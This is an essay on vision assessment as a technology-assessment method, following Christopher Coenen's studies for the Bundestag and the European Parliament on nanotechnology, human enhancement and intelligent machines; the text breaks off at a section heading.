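# Christopher Coenen and vision assessment: how technology assessors evaluate visions of the future

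## Technology assessment and the first proposals to assess visions, 2000 to 2004

Vision assessment is a method for examining far-reaching ideas about future technology, such as machines that build objects atom by atom, or hospitals full of robots. Researchers ask what an idea contains, who promotes it and why, and how it affects research and politics today, often decades before anyone can know whether the technology will work. The method comes from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany, where its director, the philosopher Armin Grunwald, proposed it between 2000 and 2004, at first with the Dutch political scientist John Grin.

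Christopher Coenen was among the first to use vision assessment, though he did not invent it. He is a political scientist and has worked at ITAS since 2003. According to *Christopher Coenen*, a short biography from the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, he heads the institute's research group "Life, Innovation, Health, and Technology" and has been editor-in-chief of the journal *NanoEthics* since 2013. He has also advised the German Bundestag and the European Parliament several times since the 2000s, on topics including technical changes to the human body and the blurring line between people and machines. The biography is undated, but it gives 2022 as the last year of FUTUREBODY, a research project he co-coordinated, so it most likely describes his posts as of 2022 or later.

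### Advice on things that do not exist yet

Technology assessment (TA) is research that studies the possible effects of a technology in order to advise parliaments, governments and the public. A parliament that allows a technology often cannot reverse the decision at short notice, and most of its members are not experts on the subject. They need findings that a layperson can follow and that set out the political options and their likely consequences. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) supplies such studies to the federal parliament. ITAS, a research institute, runs the office. In 2004 ITAS belonged to the Forschungszentrum Karlsruhe, a large public research centre, and it is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The European Parliament has a panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which commissions TA studies.

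The ITAS researcher Andreas Lösch writes in *Wie nimmt das ITAS Zukunft in den Blick?* that technology assessors usually investigate the consequences of a new technology for society and the environment, then evaluate them and pass the results to decision-makers. The philosopher Nicole Karafyllis, in *Facts or Fiction?* (2009), instead divides the task into assessing feasibility and assessing desirability. Researchers study feasibility by collecting data on prototypes and asking experts about possible breakthroughs. Desirability is harder to assess because it depends on what people want, which can be only partly measured.

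Forecasting works tolerably well when there is something to measure. Armin Grunwald's *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* gives the example of school planning. Statisticians use the existing population to project the number of pupils ten years ahead, and a ministry builds schools and hires teachers accordingly, though the projection may turn out wrong.

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described the molecular assembler, a machine that would pick atoms out of its surroundings and put them in place one at a time until it had made the desired object. In 2002 the reinsurer Munich Re reported Drexler's belief that assemblers could turn grass and water into steak. A TA researcher who wanted to estimate the effect on cattle farming would need to know the assembler's speed, energy use and price, but no assembler exists to provide these figures. Asking experts does not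 help much either, since the chemist Richard Smalley disputed Drexler's claim that assemblers could work. TA normally deals with uncertainty by presenting a range of scenarios from best case to worst case. Here the range would run from nearly free food for everybody to no effect on farming at all, which is too wide to be useful to a parliament. Lösch argues in *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken* that such ideas are too vague, speculative and contested for anyone to build scientifically sound scenarios on them.

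The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology was too speculative to have practical consequences, and in 2009 he and Arie Rip worried about the effort it wasted. His position is close to saying that TA should leave the assembler alone until somebody builds one. David Collingridge had described the problem with waiting in 1980, as part of what he called a dilemma of control. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to steer it well, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change. Grunwald goes further in his reply to Nordmann, saying that the idea of the assembler had consequences even though nobody had built one, and that TA can study those consequences now. The value of vision assessment depends largely on whether he is right about this.

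### What a vision is and what people do with it

In *Nanofuturismus*, an article from June 2004, Coenen writes that a vision, in ordinary German usage, is something imagined about the future that can be more or less realistic. He reserves the word "futuristic" for visions that look at least one or two decades ahead and foretell drastic changes to society or to the foundations of human existence. This excludes company vision statements, which are ideally realistic and tied to practice. Grunwald adds that far-reaching visions come mostly from scientists, science writers and science managers, who treat technical progress as by far the strongest force in society. They supply milestones and roadmaps, which set their work apart from science fiction. For technology assessment, a vision is therefore a far-reaching picture of a future shaped by technology, which people use in the present to attract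 attention, money or support, or to warn.

The most visible effect of visions is on funding. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative with a brochure titled *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which Grunwald reads as a direct reference to Drexler. In his older example, West German planners hoped for an almost endless supply of energy from the fast breeder, a reactor that produces new nuclear fuel as it runs. The one built at Kalkar cost about seven billion Deutsche Mark. By the time it was finished, public acceptance of nuclear power had all but vanished, not least because of the Chernobyl disaster, and the plant never produced any electricity. Although the vision did nothing for the German energy supply, subsidies, demonstrations and a growing anti-nuclear movement accompanied it while it lasted.

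Visions also help people from different fields work together. Heil, Frey and colleagues report this in *Einleitung*, based on field experiments with smart grids, electricity networks that use information technology to balance supply and demand. The participants had very different skills and jobs, and nobody could plan their cooperation in advance. The shared vision gave them a common point of reference for identifying obstacles and trying things out. Vagueness helps here because each party can read its own interests into the vision.

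Visions can also raise hopes that draw young scientists into a field and make the public more willing to accept it, or alarm that mobilises resistance. The same text may have both effects, because a reader can believe a technology will work without wanting it.

These examples make it plausible that visions matter, but observers picked them afterwards from among the visions that had caught on, and Grunwald expects that only a few visions ever reach a wide audience. Kalkar is also a weak example because the state was paying for a reactor that engineers could and did build, so ordinary energy policy might explain most of the spending. Lösch concedes in a footnote that when he and his colleagues speak of a vision's effect, they mean only an observed correlation between developments, not causation. Such a correlation is reason enough to study visions, but it doesn't show how much of the spending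 resulted from a vision.

### The book of 2000

The term "vision assessment" entered TA as the title of a book that Grin and Grunwald edited. The book is dated 2000, but ITAS announced its publication on 9 December 1999 in *Volume 4 of the series "Wissenschaftsethik und Technikfolgenbeurteilung" published* (1999).

In *Vision Assessment*, Grin and Grunwald (2000) assume that people can shape technology through the visions that guide its development. In their view, most sectors of society already have such visions, which tend to keep each sector on its established path, so anyone who wants to change course must first criticise the vision. Technology assessment therefore needs methods for assessing visions and for constructing new ones. Grunwald's chapter explains that constructing them is difficult because research programmes and environmental policy need an orientation that holds for decades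 but, in a democracy, also need public acceptance in the short run.

In the case studies, Peter Mambrey and August Tepper traced the guiding images and metaphors behind the typewriter and the personal computer. Grin critically analyzed the idea of "bloodless war" from the air, looking for the old propositions behind the new military concepts. Michael Decker wrote about robots that replace human beings. The cases are linked by a suspicion, which the closing chapter attributes to at least one of the contributors, that many so-called revolutionary visions for the 21st century rest on the same assumptions as those of the 20th. These assumptions are that certain scientific knowledge, once applied in technology, brings social progress, and that institutions able to translate such knowledge into action should guide society.

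Mambrey and Tepper's guiding images, which German researchers call *Leitbilder*, are concrete enough to act on. The departments of a company, for example, can use one to coordinate their work. This distinguishes them from Drexler's assembler. Lösch points out that nobody could turn the futuristic visions of nanotechnology into instructions of this kind. He also notes that people who tried to steer technology with *Leitbilder* could rarely demonstrate any direct success, which casts doubt on the assumption Grin and Grunwald started from.

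This may be why accounts of the method's origin differ a little. Lösch dates its development to the years after 2000, when TAB had to take a position on science-fiction-like ideas in its study of nanotechnology, the method's first large test. The name and the general programme are older, but the object of assessment changed between 2000 and 2004, from the working images of engineers and planners to pictures of a transformed world that had reached research policy and the newspapers.

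### Analysis, evaluation, management

Grunwald presented the revised idea at a seminar in Seville on 13 and 14 May 2004. The European Commission and the US National Science Foundation had commissioned the seminar, which covered new methods of forecasting, foresight and assessment. About a hundred people attended, mostly from Europe and the United States. Grunwald's paper was titled "Vision assessment as a new element of the FTA toolbox", where FTA stands for future-oriented technology analysis.

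The method has three steps: analysis, evaluation and management. Lösch takes these names from a text that Grunwald published in 2007, but the sequence is older. In June 2004 Coenen called analysis and evaluation "the first two steps" and credited a work by Grunwald from that year. Karafyllis divides the first step in two and so counts four. Researchers collect the visions of a technology, analyse their content and their strategic role in the debate, evaluate the values they imply, and finally examine their practical impact on present society. Lösch's version ends with advice rather than this study of effects.

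Decker's chapter in the 2000 book is useful for showing how the steps work. It opens in a hospital where a five-foot-tall robot greets visitors and leads them to the right ward. Other robots serve meals and feed the patients, software checks the physicians' diagnoses, and the surgeon operates with a joystick from a chair like a pilot's.

In the analysis, assessors examine what meaning such a picture gives to technology that does not exist yet, and where the picture comes from. Grunwald has since spelled out the questions, which cover who created the picture, which networks or pressure groups they belong to, what they want to achieve with it, and what data, assumptions and estimates they based it on. The resulting inventory is most useful for separating factual content from normative content. For example, the claim that a machine can bring a spoon safely to a sick person's mouth is factual,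 while the claim that a hospital should let machines feed the sick is normative. A vision normally presents both in a single scene, so a reader who finds the robot believable may also accept that the hospital should use it.

Evaluation then treats factual and normative claims differently. The analyst compares the factual claims with current research, and asks whose values the normative claims express and how they fit society's current values. The result is a judgement about which parts of the vision rest on knowledge, which on guesswork and which on preference. Heil and colleagues call the factual check indispensable, but add that it does not measure a vision's influence. Many people, for example, argued about nanotechnology in terms of self-copying nanorobots without ever literally believing in them.

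Questions of feasibility and desirability are hard to separate completely. Karafyllis points out that the phrase "future technology" already contains a value judgement, because a technology only has a future if people come to want it, buy it and use it. A forecast that hospitals will run on robots is thus partly a forecast of what patients and nurses will accept. She also argues that assessors using the method judge whether a technology is desirable without sound knowledge of whether it is feasible. In the hospital example, this criticism is partly right. People can discuss whether a machine ought to feed a patient before any machine can do it, but the answer may well depend on how gentle and reliable the machine is, which nobody can learn from the vision.

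In the third step, management, researchers advise politicians and the public rather than direct them. They present their results so that people can make informed decisions about a technology and negotiate over it democratically, without mistaking a vision for a forecast. In the hospital case, an adviser might tell a parliamentary committee which of the robots engineers could plausibly build soon, and that the committee, not the engineers, should decide who feeds patients.

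A month after the Seville seminar, Coenen wrote that he wanted such work to help disenchant visions, and he called for media research, philosophy, psychology and empirical social science to do it properly. He also saw a danger in disenchanting visions too zealously. Visions have often stood at the start of revolutionary theories, he wrote, and innovation may need a surplus of ideas even when some of them lead people to misjudge the problem. He did not explain how an adviser should tell useful surplus ideas from harmful ones.

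## Nanotechnology and human enhancement: Coenen's studies for two parliaments, 2004 to 2009

The visions that Coenen wanted to disenchant in 2004 came mainly from a small circle of technologists in the United States. Drexler expected his molecular assemblers to copy themselves. The circle also included his teacher Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil. In *Nanofuturismus*, Coenen treats their ideas as a single futurism spanning several fields of research. In the future they described, almost everything would be cheap and plentiful, and medicine would have overcome disease, ageing and even death. They also expected the new technologies to bring great powers of destruction. *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, 2009), a later study for the European Parliament, adds that Moravec thought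 people would one day download their minds onto computers. Kurzweil hoped to live to see the "singularity", the point at which a powerful artificial intelligence would completely change the world.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-copying nanorobots might escape control, a scenario known as "grey goo", and that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology might lead humanity to abolish itself. Coenen points out that Joy took his ideas directly from Drexler and Kurzweil. The optimists and the alarmists therefore disagreed about whether the future would be good, but they hardly disagreed about what the machines would be able to do, even though this was more doubtful.

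According to Coenen, Drexler's ideas somewhat influenced how the US government planned its nanotechnology programmes in the 1990s. His best-documented example is a law of November 2003. Early drafts from the House of Representatives called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. In the final version, Congress asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew to be possible. Drexler's supporters complained that the change made the study pointless, while a representative of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler seriously. Yet in the same law Congress also called for a study of responsible development, which was to consider what might happen if self-copying machines got into the natural environment. The episode shows that Drexler's ideas had reached Congress, but it provides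 little evidence about whether they changed which research was funded.

Officials also had their own visions. The US administration saw the enthusiasm these visions created as a way to attract young scientists and keep politicians and companies interested, a strategy Coenen calls "hope and hype". Since the official visions also included global abundance, an end to pollution and much longer lives, he found he could not separate them neatly from Drexler's.

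Coenen proposed to study nanofuturism in three ways. Historians and philosophers could trace the old myths in it, such as paradise, the golem or the horn of plenty. Researchers could also examine it as popular culture, in science fiction and in the writings of transhumanist groups, which hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Finally, they could regularly survey experts, students and the public, and analyse the media, to measure how far the visions shaped people's idea of nanotechnology. He expected this work to separate the worthwhile visions from the rest, so that researchers could agree on realistic guiding images.

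TAB's report on nanotechnology, which Coenen co-wrote, recommended studies of the basic problems in Drexler's ideas to judge whether the visions were feasible. Coenen saw a risk in his own office's advice, because if the results were hard to follow, the public might notice only that scientists were discussing Drexler seriously. He also admitted that an assessment of nanotechnology could give too much attention to speculation, and that other topics, such as the risks of nanoparticles, might be more urgent.

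In a Bundestag debate on 6 May 2004, members of the opposition worried that futuristic horror stories could endanger the development of nanotechnology. But a British survey from the same year, which Coenen cites, found that people knew little about nanotechnology and that such stories had hardly affected their view of it. At least in Britain, the visions' influence on research policy therefore seems a better reason to study them than the fear of a public panic.

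### Convergence in Washington and Brussels

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on technologies for improving human performance. The participants expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) to merge. The workshop's report, published in June 2002, made NBIC convergence a topic of research policy. Its editors were Mihail Roco, an engineer and leading promoter of nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion.

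The idea is that living tissue, computer chips and new materials are all made of the same atoms and molecules, so a tool that works at that level could serve several fields at once. In the report's slogan, cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and computer experts monitor and control it. A brain implant would be an obvious product of such teamwork.

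In *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, their conference report of December 2004, Coenen, Rader and Fleischer list what Roco and Bainbridge hoped for besides implants: a "new renaissance", world peace, universal prosperity, and a science able to predict how societies behave. Authorities could use this science to stop undesirable behaviour before it did serious harm. The three reviewers credited the Americans with starting a useful discussion, but found their view of society technocratic. They also objected that many of the expected breakthroughs depended on knowledge that scientists would very probably not have in the foreseeable future. Cognitive science was crucial to most of the visions, yet its limits received the least attention.

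The European Commission responded by setting up a group of 25 experts. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann edited their report in 2004. They defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that enable one another in pursuit of a common goal. They wanted society to choose the goal first, with help from the social sciences and humanities from the start. The group preferred "engineering for the mind" to "engineering of the mind". It wanted tools that help people deal with each other and make decisions, and it was sceptical of brain implants meant to raise mental ability. The experts also feared that people without enhancements would come to seem inferior. Their definition avoids the American fixation on the individual body, but it is so broad that almost any joint research project could meet it.

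The European Parliament took up the subject in 2006. Berloznik, Casert and colleagues (2006), in *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies*, a study for STOA by Flemish and Dutch assessors, combined a literature review with a "vision assessment" based on the views of four experts. One of them, James Hughes, the executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued that Europe would have to adopt enhancement to compete with Asia. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought that people were "sleepwalking into these technologies" and wanted politicians to raise public awareness. The published summary of this assessment sets out what the four hoped for and advised but contains little of the checking of facts, interests and values that Grunwald's method requires, so the term "vision assessment" evidently covered quite different work.

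The literature review was more critical. It praised the transhumanists and their fiercest opponents for raising the alarm early, but objected that both camps assumed exponential progress. At a workshop in the Parliament in June 2006, several experts doubted this assumption. One of them, Hugo De Man, expected computing to reach physical limits within 10 to 20 years. The Dutch assessor Rinie van Est complained that Europe had neither enough information nor a forum for the debate. The chair, Dorette Corbey, a member of the Parliament, agreed that somebody had to organise one.

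### The paper for the Bundestag

In March 2008 TAB published *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften* (Coenen 2008), a 266-page paper on the same debate. Coenen asked whether the term "convergence" described actual laboratory research and how the far-reaching visions were affecting research policy. He reconstructed the debate and compared political initiatives in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Spain and other countries.

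His answer to the first question was mixed. Analyses of scientific publications showed that work in the overlaps between the four fields had clearly grown over ten years, so the fields were drawing closer together. But natural scientists seldom used the new vocabulary of convergence, which was much more common in research policy and the accompanying ethical and social research.

The American initiative had already passed its peak in 2003 and 2004. It never became an official programme on the scale of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and important partners, including some from military research, had withdrawn. As they left, transhumanist authors wrote a larger share of its publications. The European Union had become the main promoter of convergence, largely without the American emphasis on enhancement. Germany had added convergence to its funding for microsystems, which combine tiny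 mechanical and electronic parts.

Coenen saw no sign of an urgent need for political action. He offered the Bundestag four fields in which it could act if it wished:

- It could treat convergence as one aspect of funding for nanotechnology and microsystems.
- It could use the idea to promote research across disciplines, preferably without deciding in advance which disciplines mattered.
- It could encourage a debate on human enhancement and perhaps fund selected technologies.
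- It could make convergence the starting point for a broad public discussion of science and technology.

Vision assessment belongs mainly to the last of these. Coenen expected it to help society clarify what it wants and to help politicians with the "management" of visions, but he did not set out a procedure for this in his summary of the options. He also recommended caution. The Bundestag could be an important forum, but any official German activity would probably attract a lot of attention, and Parliament had to decide whether it wanted that. He thought a ministry should examine the visions attached to the word "convergence" even if it funded only ordinary engineering, because American promoters had associated the term with their own hopes for a posthuman future.

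### What counts as enhancement

A year later Coenen was the first-named author of the STOA study on human enhancement, which ITAS and the Dutch Rathenau Institute completed in May 2009. Coenen and colleagues define human enhancement as a change meant to improve an individual's performance and made through a scientific or technical intervention in the body. The definition excludes school, exercise and ordinary food, though these can also improve performance.

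The authors divide interventions into three classes. A restorative or preventive treatment, such as one that returns a patient to their condition before an injury, is not an enhancement. A therapeutic enhancement treats a disease or injury but has effects that go beyond recovery. The American engineer Hugh Herr, for example, has artificial legs with wedge-shaped feet that fit into cracks in rock, so he can climb faces he could never climb before. A non-therapeutic enhancement has no medical purpose. Examples are a facelift or a healthy student's use of a drug for attention deficit disorder to concentrate.

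The authors define enhancement relative to what the person could do before, and deliberately avoid any standard of normal health. Surgery for a cleft lip therefore counts as an enhancement, even if it only brings the patient close to what is typical for humans. This definition means the authors don't have to say who is defective, but it also makes the category very large. Their conclusion that most of the enhancement technologies under discussion are still therapeutic, and often leave their users below normal function, follows partly from the definition.

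In the 2008 paper, Coenen had suggested reserving the term, in its strict sense, for long-lasting or permanent changes. The 2009 definition also includes temporary changes, so the study could examine not only plans but also the pills that students and soldiers were already taking.

Grunwald gave a reason why the line between healing and enhancing might not hold. Suppose engineers build an artificial eye as good as a natural one and call it version 1.0. They will soon start on version 2.0, which might be cheaper, but might also see in the dark. Technical improvement has no natural end, so it can continue after the patient is well and healing is complete. The argument is plausible for devices, but it shows only that engineers will want to continue. A health insurer or a regulator could still refuse to support the enhancements.

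### Visions set beside the evidence

To limit speculation, Coenen and colleagues reviewed highly visionary technologies only if at least one had received significant public funding. They then compared the promises with published research. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, helped people who had gone without sleep, but there was no consistent evidence that it improved the thinking of healthy, rested adults. A review of trials of antidepressants in healthy people also found no consistent benefit. Caffeine seemed to counter sleepiness at least as well as some of the newer drugs.

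The gap was wider for implants. Many deaf people already used cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, but retinal implants gave very little sight. A chip to replace the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, was far from clinical use, although one of its developers spoke of military applications. The authors concluded that visions of superhuman performance through brain technology had no real basis in research at the time. But they thought it highly probable that better drugs for healthy people would follow soon, mainly as a by-product of research on dementia. They based this forecast on the agreement of many experts, which is weaker support than the trials behind their verdict on existing drugs.

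The study then assesses transhumanism itself and the people who promote enhancement. Coenen and colleagues trace transhumanism to an "ideology of extreme progress" from the first half of the 20th century, which expected humans to transform their biology and settle in outer space. They find that its modern supporters present brain implants as a continuation of coffee or exercise, derive enhancement from an inborn human wish for self-improvement, and announce a revolution so vast that ordinary enhancements seem modest beside it. The authors object that the comparison with coffee hides how radical some of the plans are, and that the talk of revolution hides how little evidence there is for technologies that work in healthy people.

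Transhumanists were few, but the authors found sympathy for their ideas among influential people. The internet investor Peter Thiel had given $3.5 million to research on overcoming ageing, and NASA had agreed to house Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, at one of its research centres. Coenen examined the politics behind such alliances in "Deliberating Visions", a chapter published in 2010 that the STOA study had already drawn on. In his account, the American convergence initiative brought a set of futurist visions into research policy because each partner had its own use for them. The military research agency DARPA, for instance, could use the initiative to advertise its projects. This explanation is more convincing than a takeover by a few enthusiasts, because it also explains why the partners left once the initiative offered them less.

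The authors were also hard on transhumanism's opponents. Religious and conservative critics often accepted the transhumanists' forecasts without question, and the authors compared the dispute to a "show fight between hostile brothers" who both wanted publicity.

### Five strategies and a European body

The study compares five ways the European Union could respond. Coenen and colleagues reject a total ban on technologies that alter "human nature", because legislators would have to define human nature first and then forbid some treatments already in use. They also reject leaving everything to the market and the member states, which was closest to the situation at the time, because patients would travel to wherever the rules were loosest and the Union would have no criteria for deciding which research to fund. They consider the other three options viable because each allows some technologies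 while controlling others.

| Strategy | What the EU would do | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned pro-enhancement | Fund research on non-therapeutic enhancement within existing ethical limits | Responds to existing demand and keeps up with new technology | Harm may appear only after years |
| Reasoned restrictive | Apply the precautionary principle and ask whether a non-technical solution would do better | Builds in control over social effects | Europe may fall behind more liberal regions |
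| Systematic case-by-case | Consult experts and affected groups on each proposal | Needs no rules for technologies that do not exist | Requires permanent machinery and no clear general position |

Participants at a workshop in the European Parliament in February 2009 seemed to favour the case-by-case approach. Coenen and colleagues did not choose among the three, because they thought any choice required shared values that the Union had not yet worked out. They proposed a European body to develop them, which would provide the kind of arena that van Est had found lacking in 2006. It could be a temporary committee of the Parliament, like the one on human genetics in 2000, or a working group of the Commission that included members of the Parliament. The body would monitor research in Europe and elsewhere, survey public opinion, assess risks and prepare a policy on funding. It would also follow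 the more radical visions without letting them dominate its work.

### From "if" to "then"

In 2007 Nordmann, who had edited the European reply to Roco and Bainbridge, published the best-known objection to debates of this kind. He argued that ethicists start with a conditional claim, for example that if people could one day extend their memory with a chip, then society would have to decide who gets one. As the discussion proceeds, people forget the "if" and treat the "then" as a problem that needs an answer now. A remote possibility comes to seem urgent without any new evidence, and it takes attention away from present problems. In 2014 Nordmann extended his criticism to responsible innovation, an approach to research policy that asks scientists and others to anticipate the effects of new technology.

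In his 2010 reply, Grunwald agrees that a parliament cannot use speculation about distant technology to decide what to permit, but he argues that philosophers can still explore what the visions mean and what they assume. His main point, which he also made about the assembler, is that visions already have consequences, which assessors can study. Nordmann had come close to this view in 2004, when he wrote, in a passage that Coenen quotes, that a field which uses visions to raise money will attract visionaries. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about whether visions have effects than about whether examining visions reduces those effects or adds to them.

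In the STOA study, Coenen and colleagues largely accept Nordmann's argument and use it to criticise others. In 2007 and 2008 the journal *Nature* published articles in favour of letting healthy adults take drugs to improve their thinking. Coenen and colleagues call this a premature jump from "if" to "then", because there was so little evidence that the drugs worked. They also concede that research and public dialogue on far-reaching visions use money and intellectual effort that more urgent questions might need.

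The objection barely affects the 2008 paper, in which Coenen checked whether convergence was happening and told the Bundestag that there was no urgent need to act. The chapters of the 2009 study on evidence and promoters also hold up well, because they restored the "if" that enthusiasts had left out. The proposal for a European body is more vulnerable. Part of it concerned existing practices, such as the use of prescription drugs by healthy people and the genetic testing of embryos, which required no speculation. But the criteria it offered the body as a starting point, taken from the Italian philosopher Roberto Mordacci, included a rule against restricting the breadth of human desire. The example given was creating a person who only wants to run, which nobody knew how to do.

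The term "human enhancement" makes this mixture easy because it covers both a student's pill and a memory chip, so the urgency of the first can make the second seem urgent too. The study itself cites Grunwald's view that how to handle performance-enhancing drugs has hardly anything to do with whether humans and technology should become indistinguishable. If he is right, a single body for both was a doubtful idea, and separate rules for drugs, implants and embryo testing would have been a better answer to Nordmann.

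## Making Perfect Life: intelligent machines before the European Parliament, 2009 to 2012

In September 2009, four months after finishing the study on human enhancement, ITAS and the Rathenau Institute began a larger project for STOA called "Making Perfect Life". It also covered machines that behave like living things, so Coenen and his colleagues had to judge visions of artificial intelligence (AI).

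The Rathenau Institute led the project under its researchers Rinie van Est and Dirk Stemerding, and two other institutes, from Vienna and Karlsruhe, took part. As van Est, Stemerding and van Keulen (2011) explain in *Making Perfect Life*, the project's monitoring report, the team made a first survey between September and November 2009. It then spent about a year describing the state of research in four fields of bio-engineering: living artefacts such as artificial microbes, the human body, the brain, and intelligent artefacts, meaning robots, software agents and avatars that use AI. In a third phase, from December 2010 to September 2011, the team studied what the European Union might have to regulate. Members of the Parliament had discussed the survey's findings at a conference in November 2010, so most judgements in the 2011 report date from a year earlier.

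The project is organized around two slogans, which the economist W. Brian Arthur had also used. "Biology becoming technology" means that engineers treat organisms as machines they can redesign, for example when they turn a microbe into a chemical factory or stimulate a patient's brain with electrodes. "Technology becoming biology" means that engineers give machines features of living things, such as learning or self-repair. The slogans helped politicians approach a confusing mass of research, but they are poor categories for it. In their closing chapter, van Est and Stemerding put AI under the first trend in the text and under the second in a table.

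Four ITAS researchers wrote the chapter on intelligent artefacts: Knud Böhle, Coenen, Michael Decker and Michael Rader. They signed it jointly, so its individual judgements cannot be attributed to Coenen alone. Much of the chapter follows the steps of vision assessment. The researchers compared far-reaching ideas with current research, asked specialists about them and made recommendations to politicians.

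### Fifty years of forecasts

The ITAS authors start with AI's record. In 1956 John McCarthy proposed a research programme on the assumption that scientists could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two years later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within a decade a computer would beat the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music of high aesthetic value. The chess victory took about forty years, and chess programs still relied largely on calculating huge numbers of moves.

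Other researchers tried to imitate the brain's network of neurons, until Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised this approach as a dead end in 1969. Programs that reasoned with symbols also got stuck, because the number of combinations they had to check grew faster than any computer could handle. Funding collapsed and recovered only around 1980, when engineers began to write specialists' knowledge into "expert systems" as explicit rules. These systems were hard to keep up to date and made grotesque mistakes on unusual problems. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s.

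Making Perfect Life concluded from this history that AI was "highly vulnerable to hype". It told policymakers to look at what most researchers were doing, which was making technology more comfortable to use. The history is good evidence against trusting the dates in AI forecasts, but weaker evidence about what machines will eventually do, because the chess forecast did come true and the neural networks that Minsky and Papert had dismissed were back in commercial use by the early 1990s.

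### Eleven experts who disagreed

The authors also sent a questionnaire to eleven outside experts, including engineers, cognitive scientists and philosophers, all of whom had coordinated European research projects in the field or advised the EU at a high level. The group was too small to represent the profession, and most of its members had a stake in the research they were judging. Their answers still differed too much for the authors to report a consensus.

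One expert wanted engineers to support robots' resemblance to humans, while another thought most applications did not need it and wanted designers to make the difference between human and machine as clear as possible. Most of the experts rejected the idea that computers could or should have emotions. Several argued that emotions depend on bodily processes that a machine can only simulate. One dissenter suspected that a machine might need its own emotions to express them properly, but admitted having no idea how to build such a machine.

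The experts disagreed most about the distant future. One researcher expected that humans would merge with machines and that fully autonomous machines would surpass human intelligence. A cognitive scientist thought that the brain is essentially a computer, so engineers could approximate it in electronics, but predicted that people would blend with the technology rather than be dominated by it. An ethicist dismissed the superhuman machine as hype, often fed by unprofessional journalism. Another expert considered emotional and social interaction so challenging that they could not imagine people mistaking a machine for something living, and expected the realism of such interaction to stay very limited for many years.

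### Liability, attachment and rights

The most detailed argument concerns robots that learn. A manufacturer can test a robot before selling it, but a robot that goes on learning in somebody's home may later do things that neither the manufacturer nor the owner, who is usually no expert, could have predicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. An earlier German study recommended that manufacturers label learning robots as such, make the learning process transparent, and install a tamper-proof recorder.

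The ITAS researchers saw why this would be difficult. Before an owner can approve a new habit, the robot has to explain it, for instance by stating that it proposes to do one thing whenever it observes another. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between artificial neurons, not as statements of this kind, and nobody can tell from a weight what the robot will do in the kitchen. A recorder would therefore preserve the evidence but not make it understandable.

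Most of the experts favoured both careful engineering and new rules. One thought existing law would be enough, and another called it nonsense to hold a machine itself responsible. Three compared the owner to a parent, and one of these also mentioned pets. The comparison with a parent captures the machine's unpredictability, but it leaves out the manufacturer, who profits from the sale and is the only party able to change the design.

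On emotional attachment, the chapter asked whether society should allow companion robots for children, or for elderly people with mental disabilities, who may not understand that the robot is a machine. It suggested that informed consent might have to play a central role. It raised concerns about addiction and about families and institutions quietly handing over the duty of care to robots, but it also expected benefits for autistic people and in teaching. The chapter also reviewed research suggesting that a machine's shape matters less than its command of language, because people respond to speech and even to written text as if a person had produced it. Simple text programs already had this effect in the 1960s and 1970s.

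*Making Perfect Life* discusses rights for robots only briefly. It argues that as long as machines do not suffer and are not self-conscious, damaging one is not wrong in itself, and any restriction should rest on the consequences for people and other living beings. It does not rule out rights for future machines, because an ethics based on interests and feelings already includes animals and might one day include an advanced machine.

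### The singularity and the AAAI panel

The authors describe the singularity as a runaway chain reaction in which machines build ever better machines. The machines either replace or enslave humanity, or become its partners, in which case people live forever as minds uploaded to computers and conquer outer space. The authors call these visions "quasi-religious" and "techno-eschatological", the latter referring to religious teachings about the end of the world. They refer readers to the enhancement study for background and do not defend the label at length, but the reason for it is clear. The visions promise immortality, or threaten doom, after a single event that ends history as people know it.

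The label suits those promises but does not apply to the chain reaction, which is a factual claim about whether a machine can design a better machine and how quickly the next would follow. Grunwald's method requires analysts to separate such claims from the hopes attached to them. Here the authors skipped that step and moved on to questions they considered more realistic.

For the facts, they relied on a panel of experts that the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had organised in 2008 and 2009. According to their summary, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, and wanted the public to hear how unlikely these outcomes were. Its members still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises.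 They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, and early work on security in case criminals used AI to study people and act against them in secret.

The authors cited the panel to support their advice to concentrate on nearer developments. This was a reasonable use of expert opinion in 2010, but their own history of the field showed that AI researchers had been wrong about AI for fifty years, mostly through optimism. That record gives no assurance that the researchers would be right once they turned cautious.

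In the closing chapter of the same report, van Est and Stemerding warned policymakers against accepting spectacular visions uncritically, and added that such visions already affected how people steer and regulate technology. This is Grunwald's main argument for vision assessment, and van Est and colleagues offered little new evidence for it. They reported that the EU had spent more than €400 million on over 120 projects in cognitive systems and robotics since 1998, but they did not show that visions of superhuman machines had influenced any of this spending. They had better grounds for their complaint about oversight, because the Commission department that funded most of this research had no programme on its ethics and governance, unlike the department responsible for research in general.

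### Machines that read their users

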